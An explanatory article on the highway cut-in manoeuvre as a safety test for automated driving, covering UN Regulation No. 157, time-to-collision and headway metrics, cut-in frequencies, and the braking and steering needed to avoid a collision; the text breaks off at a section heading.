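# The cut-in scenario as a safety test for highway automated driving

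## What happens in a cut-in, and how is it measured?

A cut-in is a lane change that ends just ahead of another vehicle. Drivers cut in constantly on busy highways, and usually the driver behind gives up a little room and carries on. A cut-in becomes dangerous when the gap is short or the vehicle behind is travelling much faster than the one moving in, because the vehicle behind must then react within a second or two. Regulators and carmakers use the cut-in as one of the standard tests for cars that drive themselves on highways. They call the car under test the ego vehicle and the one that changes lane the cutting-in vehicle.

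In one example, the ego vehicle drives at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and a car in the lane to its right drives at 90 km/h (25.0 m/s). At first, little is visible from the ego vehicle. The other driver checks a mirror and perhaps indicates or adjusts speed slightly. The car then drifts towards the lane marking at 1.0 m/s. When its front tyre crosses the marking, it is 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, whose lane had been clear.

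*Why Studying Cut-ins?* (Lu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) splits this sequence into a preparation phase and an execution phase. Preparation begins when the driver forms the intention to cut in and lasts until the car starts to move sideways. Execution covers the rest of the sideways movement, including crossing the lane marking. Nobody outside the cutting-in vehicle can observe when the intention forms, so the ego vehicle has to infer it or wait for the sideways movement.

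To compare cut-ins, engineers need to measure them all at the same agreed moment. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) uses the moment when the outside of the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the outer edge of the lane marking. This is called the lane intrusion point, and the 20 m between the cars in the example is measured there. If lanes are 3.5 m wide and the car is 1.8 m wide, a car in the middle of its lane has 0.85 m between its side and the marking. It must move 1.15 m sideways to reach the lane intrusion point, which takes 1.15 s at 1.0 m/s. The ego vehicle gains almost 13 m in that time, so the cars were about 33 m apart when the drift began.

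### How cars come to cut in

One example of a cut-in is a slower car pulling out ahead of the ego vehicle. *Eco-driving Accounting for Interactive Cut-in Vehicles* (2024) gives a typical reason, which is that slow traffic begins earlier in the car's own lane than in the ego vehicle's, so the car moves into the gap ahead of the ego vehicle to avoid it. This kind of cut-in can give some warning. In *Hybrid Eyes* (2022), a study in which drivers help an automated car predict what others will do, the car can anticipate a cut-in when a vehicle in the right lane closes in on the one ahead of it. The difficulty is the speed difference, since the slower car has had little time to accelerate.

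A faster car can also overtake and squeeze in. *A Deep Learning Framework for Generation and Analysis of Driving Scenario Trajectories* (2020) uses the word cut-in only for this form, and counts only vehicles that pass on the left, move over and stay in front for at least two seconds. The gap grows as long as the overtaking car stays faster, but the situation becomes dangerous if it then brakes. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, describe such a case from the driving records of the robotaxi company Waymo. The other car was 12 m ahead of the Waymo vehicle and faster when it started to move over. By the time it entered the lane it was braking, and the Waymo vehicle was closing on it at 3.0 m/s from 7.6 m. When the lane change ended, the gap was 5.0 m and the closing speed had risen to 4.4 m/s, so at that rate they would have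 collided in 1.1 s. The Waymo vehicle braked, and three seconds later the two speeds were about equal.

A driver merging from an entry ramp or an ending lane has to move over before the lane runs out, even if there is no comfortable gap. *Hybrid Eyes* includes a highway that narrows from three lanes to two, and a dividing highway on which a vehicle crosses two lanes. The automated system in the study would have predicted neither move. Its software treated the dividing highway as an ordinary four-lane road, whereas a human driver could use the signs and the other car's indicators.

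Another kind of cut-in happens in dense traffic, when a car pushes into a short gap between two others moving at about the same speed. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) looks for cut-ins where the follower is 1.0 to 4.5 seconds behind its leader and the speed difference is large enough to tempt the other driver to overtake. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at 100 km/h with an ordinary gap of 39 m. If a 4.5 m car settles exactly in the middle, it leaves about 17 m on either side, so the ego vehicle loses more than half its following distance even though no car is closing on another.

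Lu and colleagues know of no standard method for deciding how close the newcomer must be for a lane change to count as a cut-in. They thought an earlier study's limit of 75 m, measured when the sideways movement starts, was far too generous. They tried five limits from 10 to 30 m on 3,787 lane changes that a drone had filmed over German highways. The tightest limit yielded 458 cut-ins and the loosest 1,395, so any estimate of how common cut-ins are depends heavily on the limit chosen. A distance limit alone also does not account for how fast the cars approach each other. The example case, at about 33 m when the drift begins, would not count as a cut-in under any of the five limits, although the ego vehicle covers the extra 3 m or so in a fraction of a second.

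In their comparison, drivers who started a lane change within 10 m of the follower were accelerating 33% of the time in the two seconds after crossing the lane marking, against 49% for the rest. The ego vehicle therefore has less reason to expect a vehicle that cuts in close to pull away.

### Who is driving the ego vehicle

Many cars can steer and keep their distance on a highway without the driver's help, but that does not make them automated in the legal sense. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) explains that at level 2 of the industry standard SAE J3016, which is driver assistance, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises and remains responsible. From level 3 upwards, the system handles the whole driving task within its permitted conditions, and the person may do something else. British law makes the same distinction, according to the Vehicle Certification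 Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. It counts a car as driving itself when no person is controlling it or has to keep watch over it.

Speed and hands-free driving do not indicate a system's level of automation. Autohaus' *Autonom bis 130 km/h auf der Autobahn* (2026) describes a Mercedes system that will let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h but is still level 2. The level matters in a cut-in because an assisted driver is supposed to catch what the system misses, while an automated system has to handle the cut-in alone, since the person may be reading.

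Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems (ALKS). Once the driver switches it on, an ALKS keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed for long periods without further input. It may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original regulation allowed speeds only up to 60 km/h, which made an ALKS primarily a traffic jam assistant, according to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Since 4 January 2023, authorities may approve these systems for speeds up to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes by itself when it has to bring the car to safety.

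Carmakers are still working towards that ceiling. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes left its level 3 system out of the 2026 S-Class in the United States and is developing one for up to 130 km/h (81 mph). TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese carmaker had put several vehicles on the road for these level 3 tests.

### The basic quantities

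Six quantities describe a cut-in well enough to compare it with others. The table gives their values at the lane intrusion point of the example.

| Quantity | Definition | Example case |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Distance from the ego vehicle's front to the cutting-in vehicle's rear | 20 m |
| Closing speed | Ego vehicle's speed minus cutting-in vehicle's speed | 36.1 − 25.0 = 11.1 m/s |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Gap divided by closing speed | 20 / 11.1 = 1.8 s |
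| Time headway | Gap divided by the ego vehicle's own speed | 20 / 36.1 = 0.55 s |
| Lateral speed | Speed at which the cutting-in vehicle moves sideways | 1.0 m/s |
| Jerk | Rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³ | Depends on the braking |

TTC is the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed. It is defined only while the ego vehicle is faster. Analysts often set thresholds for it. *Addressing unobserved heterogeneity at road user level* (2022), a study of traffic at a tunnel toll plaza, uses 3 s for a slight conflict and 1.5 s for a severe one. The example's 1.8 s lies between them. Such thresholds do not transfer well from toll plazas to highways because the same TTC requires harder braking at a higher closing speed. TTC also does not reflect sideways position. At the lane intrusion point of the example, the two cars are still 0.55 m apart sideways if the ego vehicle is in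 the middle of its lane, and a cutting-in driver who noticed the mistake could steer back.

Time headway is the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the spot where the other car's rear is now. Authorities in several countries use it to recommend following distances and as a threshold for fines, according to *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021). *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 s for people following another car on highways, which is 51 m at 130 km/h. The cut-in leaves the ego vehicle with 20 m, and few people would choose to follow that closely.

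The faster the cutting-in vehicle moves sideways, the less warning the ego vehicle has. At a lateral speed of 1.0 m/s, the cutting-in vehicle takes 1.15 s to get from the middle of its lane to the lane intrusion point, compared with the 2.3 s it would take at 0.5 m/s.

Jerk matters because brakes do not reach full force at once. The United Nations' reference drivers are computer models of a competent and careful human. One of them builds up braking at 12.65 m/s³, so it needs almost half a second to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². In the example, the gap shrinks by about 5 m in that time, a quarter of its original length.

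### Why TTC and headway can disagree

TTC and headway divide the same gap by different speeds because they apply to different events. *Probabilistic Uncertainty-Aware Risk Spot Detector for Naturalistic Driving* (2023) explains that TTC assumes both cars hold their speeds, while headway fits the case in which the car ahead suddenly stops where it is and the follower drives on at constant speed. If the headway is longer than the follower's reaction time, which is about a second for an average person, the follower has some time left to brake, but the 0.55 s headway in the example leaves none.

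TTC divided by headway equals the ego vehicle's speed divided by the closing speed. In the example, this ratio is 36.1 / 11.1, or about 3.3. It grows without limit as the closing speed falls towards zero.

Headway and TTC can give opposite assessments of the same cut-in. If the cutting-in vehicle in the example drives at 126 km/h instead of 90, the gap is still 20 m and the headway still 0.55 s, but the closing speed drops to 1.1 m/s and TTC rises to 18 s. Judged by TTC, this cut-in is harmless, but if the other driver then brakes at 6 m/s² and the ego vehicle does nothing, the cars collide after 2.4 s. Conversely, if a lorry at 50 km/h pulls out 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle, the headway is 1.7 s, longer than people usually keep, but TTC is 2.7 s and falling, and the ego vehicle has to slow down by 80 km/h.

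In real traffic the first kind of disagreement is common. Alhuraish and colleagues collected 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's automated cars. In 91.4% of them the Waymo car was not closing at the moment of entry, so TTC did not exist and screening by TTC would have discarded them. The typical cutting-in driver was about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car and entered with a gap of 7.6 m. They had to grade severity by the gap alone, which was below 10 m in 68% of the cases. The median speed of the cutting-in cars was only 52 km/h, so the data do not represent traffic at 130 km/h. The distances also call for some caution, because the median of the smallest distance during the manoeuvre is given as 12.1 m, which cannot be right if the gap at entry was 7.6 m. This does not affect the finding that TTC was usually undefined, which depends on speeds.

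The same quantities describe two other scenarios that Regulation No. 157 names alongside the cut-in. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the ego vehicle's lane and may reveal a stationary car. If it does, the closing speed is the ego vehicle's full speed, so TTC and headway are equal. In the braking lead vehicle scenario, the vehicle ahead stays in the lane and suddenly slows down. TTC is undefined while the two speeds match, but it becomes finite when the braking starts and shrinks as the braking continues.

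## Why is the cut-in a standard test of highway driving?

Safe highway driving depends mostly on keeping enough distance from the vehicle ahead. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to stay far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops. A cut-in makes this rule harder to follow because another driver decides how large the gap is.

Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, turn the Convention's wording into a formula. If both vehicles can brake equally hard, the follower needs a distance of

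(v_f² − v_p²) / 2a + v_f · δ

where v_f is the follower's speed, v_p the speed of the vehicle ahead, a the braking both can achieve and δ the follower's reaction time. They take 8 m/s² for a dry road, 0.3 s for an automated car and 2 s for a human, which allows for people braking too gently at first. When both vehicles drive at 130 km/h, the first term is zero, so the automated car needs 11 m and the human 72 m. In the example case the ego vehicle is 11.1 m/s faster than the cutting-in vehicle, and the first term alone comes to 42 m. Even with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the ego vehicle would need 53 m, and it has 20 m. It can still avoid a crash if the other driver does not brake, but it has lost its protection against the worst case without doing anything wrong.

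Regulation No. 157 requires an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) to avoid hitting a leading vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance.

### Late and ambiguous signs

A vehicle that has been in the lane for some time is straight ahead, where a car's sensors work best. A vehicle cutting in comes from the side, and the shorter the gap, the larger the angle. In the example, the other car is about 33 m ahead when it starts to drift, only 6 degrees off straight ahead. The car that cut in on the Waymo vehicle in the case described earlier was 12 m ahead when it started to move over, at an angle of about 16 degrees if the lanes were 3.5 m wide. A car that overtakes and then squeezes in was alongside a moment before, outside the view of any forward sensor. Detection at the edge of the sensors' view is therefore a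 problem mainly with short gaps and overtaking cars.

The system must detect both the vehicle and its sideways movement. In *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, a report by the British insurers' test centre Thatcham Research, Leggett and Calcroft point out that detecting sideways movement is hard for systems that rely on radar alone when several nearby vehicles have different sideways speeds. Radar measures an object's approach speed directly, but the system has to calculate sideways speed from a series of positions.

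Even a perfectly measured sideways movement may not be the start of a cut-in, because drivers wander within their lanes. One of the reference drivers in Regulation No. 157 treats anything up to 0.375 m from the middle of the lane as normal, and needs another 0.4 s to judge the risk once a vehicle moves further. At 1.0 m/s, the cutting-in vehicle in the example has moved 0.78 m by then. Its tyre is just short of the marking, and the gap has shrunk from 33 m to 24 m. Researchers who study recordings have an easier task. Lu and colleagues first find when a car crosses the marking and then search backwards for the start of the movement, so they never have to deal with a drift that doesn't lead to a crossing.

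Drivers often fail to signal in emergencies, when other drivers most need the warning. The US road safety agency NHTSA describes a study of commuters in and around Washington, D.C., in which 85% of drivers signalled before a planned lane change to the left, but only 24% did when they swerved left to avoid a crash ahead.

### Braking for nothing

Braking at every drift in response to this uncertainty would also be a fault. Regulation No. 157 requires an ALKS to restore its following distance after a cut-in without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary. The system must also guard against string instability, in which each following vehicle amplifies a change of speed until drivers further back have to brake much harder than the first one did.

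The vehicles behind the ego vehicle are often close. UDV's *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), a study by the German insurers' accident researchers, used drones to film traffic on German motorways. On three-lane sections, 35 to 49% of the time gaps between vehicles were below two seconds at speeds between 100 and 140 km/h. By Althoff and Lösch's formula, a human driver at 130 km/h needs two seconds to be safe behind a car that brakes hard. A cut-in test that only records whether the ego vehicle hit the cutting-in vehicle would therefore favour a system that brakes hard at every slight movement in the next lane, which endangers the people behind.

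### How often cut-ins happen

Cut-ins are common in recordings of everyday driving, including Lu and colleagues' drone footage. *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* uses a large archive of American truck trips, and *CAN Coach* (2021) reports the cut-ins drivers encountered during an experiment on a remote freeway.

| Source | Country and sample | Cut-ins | Rate |
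|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Germany, 2017–2018, 45,000 km on six highways | 1,395 starting within 30 m | One per 32 km |
| Lu and colleagues | Same recordings | 458 starting within 10 m | One per 98 km |
| *Analysis of Car Cut-ins Between Trucks Based on Existing Naturalistic Driving Data* | United States, 2.1 million miles by truck | About 18,500 close cut-ins | About one per 180 km |
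| *CAN Coach* | United States, drives of nearly an hour | 2.6 per drive | Between two and three an hour |

The rates are not directly comparable, because the sources count cut-ins differently. The German figures are minimums, since Lu and colleagues discarded lane changes during which the follower changed. Still, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a busy German highway can expect a cut-in within 30 m roughly every 20 minutes.

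Most cut-ins are harmless. *Improvement of Collision Avoidance in Cut-In Maneuvers Using Time-to-Collision Metrics* (2025) classifies a cut-in as non-critical if it is gradual and leaves enough room, if it happens at low speed or on an empty road, or if the other driver signals it early. Each requires the ego vehicle to slow down slightly at most.

How often the ego vehicle is closing on the vehicle cutting in depends heavily on the traffic. In the Waymo recordings, it usually was not closing. On German motorways, UDV found the opposite for drivers who moved from the right-hand to the middle lane. In 30% of these changes, the gap was less than 100 m. The vehicle behind was faster in at least 80% of those cases, and faster by 20 km/h or more in about a quarter. The example case, with a speed difference of 40 km/h and a gap of 20 m, is an extreme version of a manoeuvre common on German motorways.

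Crash statistics are less clear because they have no category for cut-ins. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro et al., 2019) sorts American crashes into nine main groups, with lane changes in one and rear-end crashes in another. A crash in which a driver hits the back of a car that has just cut in could plausibly be counted in either.

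UDV evaluated about 23,000 injury crashes on motorways in five German states from 2017 to 2019. Police cited a lane-change error in roughly 10% of them, with some exceptions, and insufficient distance in 34 to 47%. In a sample of 300 crash descriptions from three of the states, 28 (9%) included a lane change before or during the crash. Applied to the 17,755 injury crashes on German motorways in 2022, that share would be about 1,600 a year. Only some of these are cut-in crashes, because a driver who changes lanes can also scrape a car alongside or hit the one ahead. Police may also have recorded some cut-ins as distance errors, because a driver who has just been cut off is following too closely.

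UDV also filmed five motorway junctions, where it counted 16 to 65 lane changes per 100 vehicles, compared with 4 to 20 on open road. It found no direct link between these lane changes and crashes. Five junctions are a small sample, and UDV does not rule out an indirect effect, where a lane change makes several drivers brake and leads to a collision further back. But if lane changes were generally dangerous, a link should have appeared at junctions with so many of them.

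Dangerous cut-ins are rare. The commuter study that NHTSA describes followed its drivers for 12 to 13 months each and identified 135 lane-change events, of which three were crashes and the rest near-crashes. Developers therefore cannot wait for dangerous cut-ins to turn up in recorded traffic. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the short-gap cut-in as their example of an interaction so rare in driving data that engineers have to generate it artificially. The cut-in suits a test well because it is frequent enough that every highway system will meet it, while its dangerous versions are too rare for road trials alone to cover.

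### The cost of a longer gap

A longer following distance gives the ego vehicle more time if the vehicle ahead brakes, but it also leaves more room for other vehicles to cut in. In the American truck data, the probability of a cut-in rose once the truck was more than 23.5 m behind the vehicle ahead, which is less than one second at 90 km/h. After a cut-in, the truck often had to brake and drop back another 15.5 m from the vehicle it had originally followed.

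Critics of cautious automated cars say that other drivers could keep cutting in indefinitely, because each time the car drops back to restore a safe gap, another driver fills it. Some of them conclude that it would be safer to follow too closely on purpose. Althoff and Lösch tested this argument on real traffic that cameras recorded in June 2005 on two American roads, using 6,101 vehicles on the US-101 highway and 2,442 on Lankershim Boulevard, a city road. They kept every vehicle on its recorded path and checked whether its following distance would have been safe with a human's reaction time and with an automated car's. The table shows the share of unsafe distances, leaving out vehicles more than five times the safe distance apart.

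| | US-101, human | US-101, automated | Boulevard, human | Boulevard, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While following in lane | 61.0% | 1.1% | 51.6% | 3.3% |
| Just before another vehicle merges | 28.9% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 0.9% |
| Just after it has merged | 78.6% | 14.1% | 48.3% | 10.6% |

They conclude that an automated car could follow as closely as people do and still be safe almost all the time, so it would not need the unusually long gaps that attract cut-ins. The second row also suggests that tailgating does not reliably keep other cars out, since almost 29% of the merging drivers on US-101 moved into gaps that were already too short for a human follower.

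The result depends on a reaction time of 0.3 s and on the assumption that the automated car tracks every vehicle around it without further delay. It also depends on how closely the law lets the car follow. At a steady 130 km/h, the study's formula gives an automated car a safe distance of 11 m, whereas the recommended minimum in Germany is half the speed in metres, or 65 m. Above 60 km/h, Regulation No. 157 requires an ALKS to keep the minimum distance of the country it drives in, so it may have to leave a gap several times longer than the study assumes. The study cannot show how many other vehicles would move into such a gap, because its vehicles only repeated what human drivers had done.

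A cut-in delays the ego vehicle only slightly. Suppose the ego vehicle follows at 65 m and a car 4.5 m long settles in the middle of the gap, leaving 30 m. The ego vehicle has to drop back 35 m, which takes 25 s if it drives 5 km/h slower than the newcomer, and it arrives about one second later. Even ten cut-ins would delay it by only ten seconds. The more serious problem is that after each cut-in the ego vehicle spends about 25 s at a short headway, exposed if the newcomer brakes.

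Other drivers may also treat automated cars differently. Alhuraish and colleagues compared the 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymo's cars with 3,172 ahead of human drivers nearby. The median gap was 9.6 m ahead of the human drivers and about 2 m shorter ahead of Waymo's cars, and a similar difference remained when they compared only cases at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit a car they expect to give way, while others trust its braking. But gaps under 5 m were rarer ahead of Waymo's cars (9.1% against 14.4%), which fits poorly with drivers recklessly exploiting them. They also found 4.5 times as many cut-ins ahead of human drivers, but each recording contains one Waymo car and often many human drivers, so these counts do not support their claim that Waymo's longer following distance leads to fewer cut-ins.

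### How the cut-in entered the test lists

UN Regulation No. 157, which dates from January 2021, made the cut-in part of the approval of automated cars. The United Nations treaty register now lists 57 parties to it. An annex classes the cut-in, the cut-out and lead-vehicle braking as critical scenarios, meaning that an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) may be unable to avoid a collision in some versions of them. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a reference driver with a headway of 2.0 s avoids a collision with every stationary vehicle that a cut-out reveals in the simulated cases, and with a lead vehicle braking at up to 1.0 g (9.8 m/s²). The annex gives no such headway for the cut-in, because the ego vehicle does not choose the headway. It instead has a set of charts for each speed that separate preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones.

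ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for evaluating automated driving with scenarios, lists the cut-in among the movements of surrounding vehicles in its highway catalogue. The catalogue combines these movements with different road layouts and with what the ego vehicle is doing.

Consumer testing took up the cut-in partly because regulators had already done so. Leggett and Calcroft drafted a rating scheme for automated lane keeping systems (ALKS) when nobody in Britain could buy a car with one. They chose the cut-in and the cut-out for their trial tests because both are demanding for the sensors and easy for buyers and lawmakers to understand. Both were also already in Regulation No. 157 and in the tests of Euro NCAP, the European consumer crash-test programme, so manufacturers would have little extra work. These reasons are sensible, but the last one means that a scenario can stay in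 use simply because existing tests already include it.

Leggett and Calcroft note that Regulation No. 157 and Euro NCAP define lateral speed differently. Leggett and Calcroft use the average over the whole lane change, so a move of 3.6 m in 3.6 s counts as 1.0 m/s. In a smooth lane change, the car moves sideways fastest around the middle, at roughly one and a half times the average, which is about where it crosses the marking. A cut-in of "1.0 m/s" can therefore give noticeably less warning in one test than in another.

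### What cut-outs and braking vehicles test instead

A cut-out mainly tests whether the system can detect what is beyond the vehicle ahead. Leggett and Calcroft describe how hard it is to distinguish that vehicle from the stationary car beyond it while one still partly hides the other. A basic system follows only the vehicle directly ahead, whereas a better one tracks two or more and can react earlier, which matters more as speed rises. From 130 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 81 m to stop, not counting reaction time, but a headway of 2.0 s is only 72 m. The annex's reassuring result for 60 km/h therefore does not apply at this speed, and a system that detects the stationary car only when the lane clears will hit it if the vehicle ahead swerved at the last moment.

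Lead-vehicle braking tests whether the ego vehicle keeps its distance and reacts quickly. The lead vehicle is already in the lane, so the system does not have to predict whether it will enter. One of the United Nations' reference driver models skips the sideways check in this scenario.

On real roads, the scenarios can combine. In the Waymo case, the other driver cut in and then braked. Regulation No. 157's specific requirement for cut-ins is based on the assumption that the cutting-in vehicle holds its speed, and its requirement for braking vehicles does not apply when a cut-in has just shortened the gap. A cut-in followed by braking can therefore fall outside both requirements, so that only the regulation's general duty to avoid foreseeable and preventable collisions applies.

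## What does a cut-in demand of brakes, tyres and steering?

After a cut-in, the ego vehicle has to brake to the other car's speed before the gap closes, or steer around that car. The tyres supply the force for both, and the force needed depends mainly on the closing speed and how soon the ego vehicle reacts.

### Required deceleration

Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at a constant rate a while the cutting-in vehicle holds its speed. The closing speed Δv falls steadily to zero in a time of Δv / a. Its average over that time is Δv / 2, so the gap shrinks by Δv² / 2a. If this is exactly the gap d, the cars just avoid touching, and solving for a gives the required deceleration:

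a = Δv² / 2d

In the example case, the required deceleration is 11.1² / (2 × 20), or 3.1 m/s², well under half of what a car can manage on a dry road. It rises with the square of the closing speed. If the ego vehicle had been driving at 110 km/h instead of 130, the closing speed would have been half as high and the required deceleration only 0.8 m/s².

No system reacts instantly, and the gap shrinks at the full closing speed until braking starts. With a delay τ, the formula becomes Δv² / 2(d − Δv · τ). The table applies this to the example, counting the delay from the lane intrusion point.

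| Delay before braking | Gap left | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 m | 3.1 m/s² |
| 0.75 s | 11.7 m | 5.3 m/s² |
| 1.15 s | 7.2 m | 8.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 3.3 m | 18.5 m/s² |

The first 0.75 s of delay adds about 2 m/s² to the required deceleration, and the next 0.4 s adds more than 3 m/s². After a delay of 1.5 s, no ordinary car could brake hard enough. Braking earlier helps just as much. The cars were about 33 m apart when the cutting-in car began to drift, and a system that braked at that moment would have needed only 1.9 m/s².

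*Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers distracted 64 drivers on a test track and warned them at a TTC of 2.1 s, about 33 m from a collision at 55 km/h. The drivers were free to brake or steer, but only a quarter avoided the collision. By the formula, braking at 3.5 m/s² would have been enough with no delay, but after a delay of about 1.2 s even 8 m/s² would have been too little.

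The required deceleration is also a minimum because it assumes that the other driver does not brake. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* gives a more general formula, which adds the cutting-in vehicle's deceleration to the ego vehicle's required deceleration. In the example, if the other driver brakes gently at 2 m/s², the requirement rises from 3.1 to 5.1 m/s².

It also leaves the cars bumper to bumper at the end. A variant of the formula subtracts a safety distance from the gap. To finish half a second behind the cutting-in vehicle, which is 12.5 m at 90 km/h, the ego vehicle would have to brake at 8.2 m/s². Finishing a full second behind requires a 25 m gap, but only 20 m is left at the lane intrusion point, so the ego vehicle would have to slow below the other car's speed for a while and drop back.

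### How braking builds up

Brakes need time to reach full force, so the formula is optimistic even for a system that decides instantly. If deceleration rises at a constant jerk j, it reaches a after a time a / j. The ego vehicle brakes at half strength on average during this build-up, which has nearly the same effect as waiting for half the build-up time and then braking fully.

In the example, the gap shrinks by 5 m while the United Nations' reference driver builds up to braking at 6 m/s². Only about half of that is a real loss, because the car is already slowing down during the build-up. Instant braking at 6 m/s² would use 10.3 m of the gap, and the build-up raises this to 12.9 m. That leaves 0.64 s to detect the cut-in and decide to brake, instead of the 0.87 s that instant braking would allow.

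Automatic emergency braking can be faster. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues modelled a compact car in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*. The car starts to slow 0.065 s after the brake command, and its deceleration then rises at 25 m/s³ to 10 m/s². The rise takes 0.4 s, so the lag and build-up together are equivalent to a delay of about 0.27 s. At the example's closing speed, this adds 2.9 m to the 6.2 m needed for the braking itself, an increase of almost half.

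### How hard the cutting-in vehicle steers

The sideways movement of a cut-in also needs tyre force, and it limits how suddenly a vehicle can appear in the lane. In a smooth lane change, the car accelerates sideways and then slows its sideways movement again. If the acceleration follows one full sine wave over the duration T, its peak for a lane change of width W is

2πW / T²

A 3.5 m lane change has a peak lateral acceleration of 0.9 m/s² when it takes 5 s and 2.4 m/s² when it takes 3 s. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* reports a mean lane-change duration of 4.3 s on highways, which corresponds to a peak of 1.2 m/s².

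Real lane changes are mostly gentle. Kruber and colleagues analysed drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, the same recordings that Lu and colleagues searched for cut-ins. The highest lateral acceleration was 1.6 m/s². By the formula, a 3.5 m lane change with that peak takes 3.7 s, so one completed in 3 s would have needed a higher lateral acceleration than any in the recordings. However, the recordings cover only sunny weather with little wind, and smoothing the data may have flattened short peaks. Emergency swerves are also too rare to expect in a sample like this.

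Automated lane changes can be gentler still. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) drove five cars with lane-change assistance on a highway near Nashville. Each system repeated almost the same movement every time, close to a sine wave but slightly quicker at the start than at the end. The curves they fitted give peak lateral accelerations of 0.3 to 0.4 m/s² for four cars and 0.8 m/s² for the fifth. The fifth car finished in about 5 s, compared with 7 s or more for the others, and its occupants never found the manoeuvre uncomfortable.

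The differing definitions of lateral speed also affect how hard the other car steers in a test. In a sine-wave lane change of width W and duration T, the peak lateral speed is 2W / T, twice the average. If 1.0 m/s is the peak speed, a 3.5 m lane change takes 7 s and lateral acceleration peaks at 0.45 m/s². If it is the average, the change takes 3.5 s and lateral acceleration peaks at 1.8 m/s², four times as high.

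### Braking or steering around

The ego vehicle could also avoid the collision by steering around the cutting-in vehicle. At high closing speeds, steering takes less distance than braking. Braking distance grows with the square of the closing speed. A swerve takes the same time at any closing speed, as long as the tyres can supply the lateral acceleration, so the distance it needs grows only in proportion to the closing speed.

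By the sine-wave formula, a sidestep of width y with a peak lateral acceleration a_y takes √(2πy / a_y). A 2 m sidestep at 6 m/s² therefore takes 1.45 s. The table compares this sidestep with braking at 7.6 m/s², excluding reaction time and build-up.

| Closing speed | Distance used by braking | Distance used by steering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (example case) | 8 m | 16 m |
| 79 km/h | 32 m | 32 m |
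| 130 km/h (stationary obstacle) | 86 m | 52 m |

Braking and steering are equally effective at 79 km/h, though other estimates of this crossover speed are somewhat lower. Esquer and colleagues simulated emergency lane changes with up to 10 m/s² of lateral acceleration and found that steering began to outperform braking at about 60 km/h. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites a study that put the crossover at 18.6 m/s, or 67 km/h. In *Collision avoidance with automatic braking and swerving*, Ackermann, Isermann and colleagues calculated 71.6 km/h for a 3.6 m sidestep.

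These figures rest on different assumptions about how the manoeuvre ends. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the car accelerates sideways at a constant rate until it is clear. At that point it is still moving sideways fast, so it needs more room to straighten up. Under that assumption, the crossover for the 2 m sidestep in the table would be only 45 km/h, but the car would need about 4 m of width in total, which is more than a lane.

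In the example case, braking is the better emergency response because it needs half the distance that steering does. Steering is not difficult either if the ego vehicle reacts immediately. The two cars would meet 1.8 s after the lane intrusion point, when the cutting-in vehicle has moved another 1.8 m sideways and overlaps the ego vehicle's path by 1.25 m. A sidestep of 1.25 m in 1.8 s peaks at 2.4 m/s², less than the 3.1 m/s² that braking requires. But halving the time left before the collision quadruples the acceleration needed for steering and doubles that needed for braking. After a delay of 0.75 s, the same sidestep needs 7.1 m/s² and braking needs 5.3 m/s².

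Steering also needs the next lane to be free. The ego vehicle has 0.85 m between its side and the left-hand marking. If the cutting-in vehicle carries on to the middle of the lane, the ego vehicle has to move at least 1.8 m to pass it, which puts the ego vehicle almost a metre into the next lane. Another car may be there or approaching quickly from behind.

At high closing speeds, the last moment to brake comes before the last moment to steer, so a system that waits to steer gives up the option of avoiding the crash by braking. Ackermann and colleagues' system therefore predicts, at the last moment to brake, whether the next lane will still be free when it has to steer. They simulated an ego vehicle at 100 km/h closing on a car at 25 km/h, with a third car on the left. When the third car drove at 120 km/h, the system waited another 1.2 s and steered. At 150 km/h, the third car would have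 blocked the lane, so the system braked at once. The decision depends on the prediction, which assumes that the third car keeps its speed.

Braking reduces the impact speed even if it fails to prevent a crash, whereas a failed swerve may not, and can involve a car that had nothing to do with the cut-in. According to *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022), drivers mostly brake rather than steer to avoid a collision. UN Regulation No. 157 lets an automated lane keeping system (ALKS) cross a lane marking in an emergency only if this is at least as safe as braking. The system must have enough information about traffic ahead, beside and behind, and must not force a driver in the next lane to brake harder than they can manage.

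### Braking and cornering share the same grip

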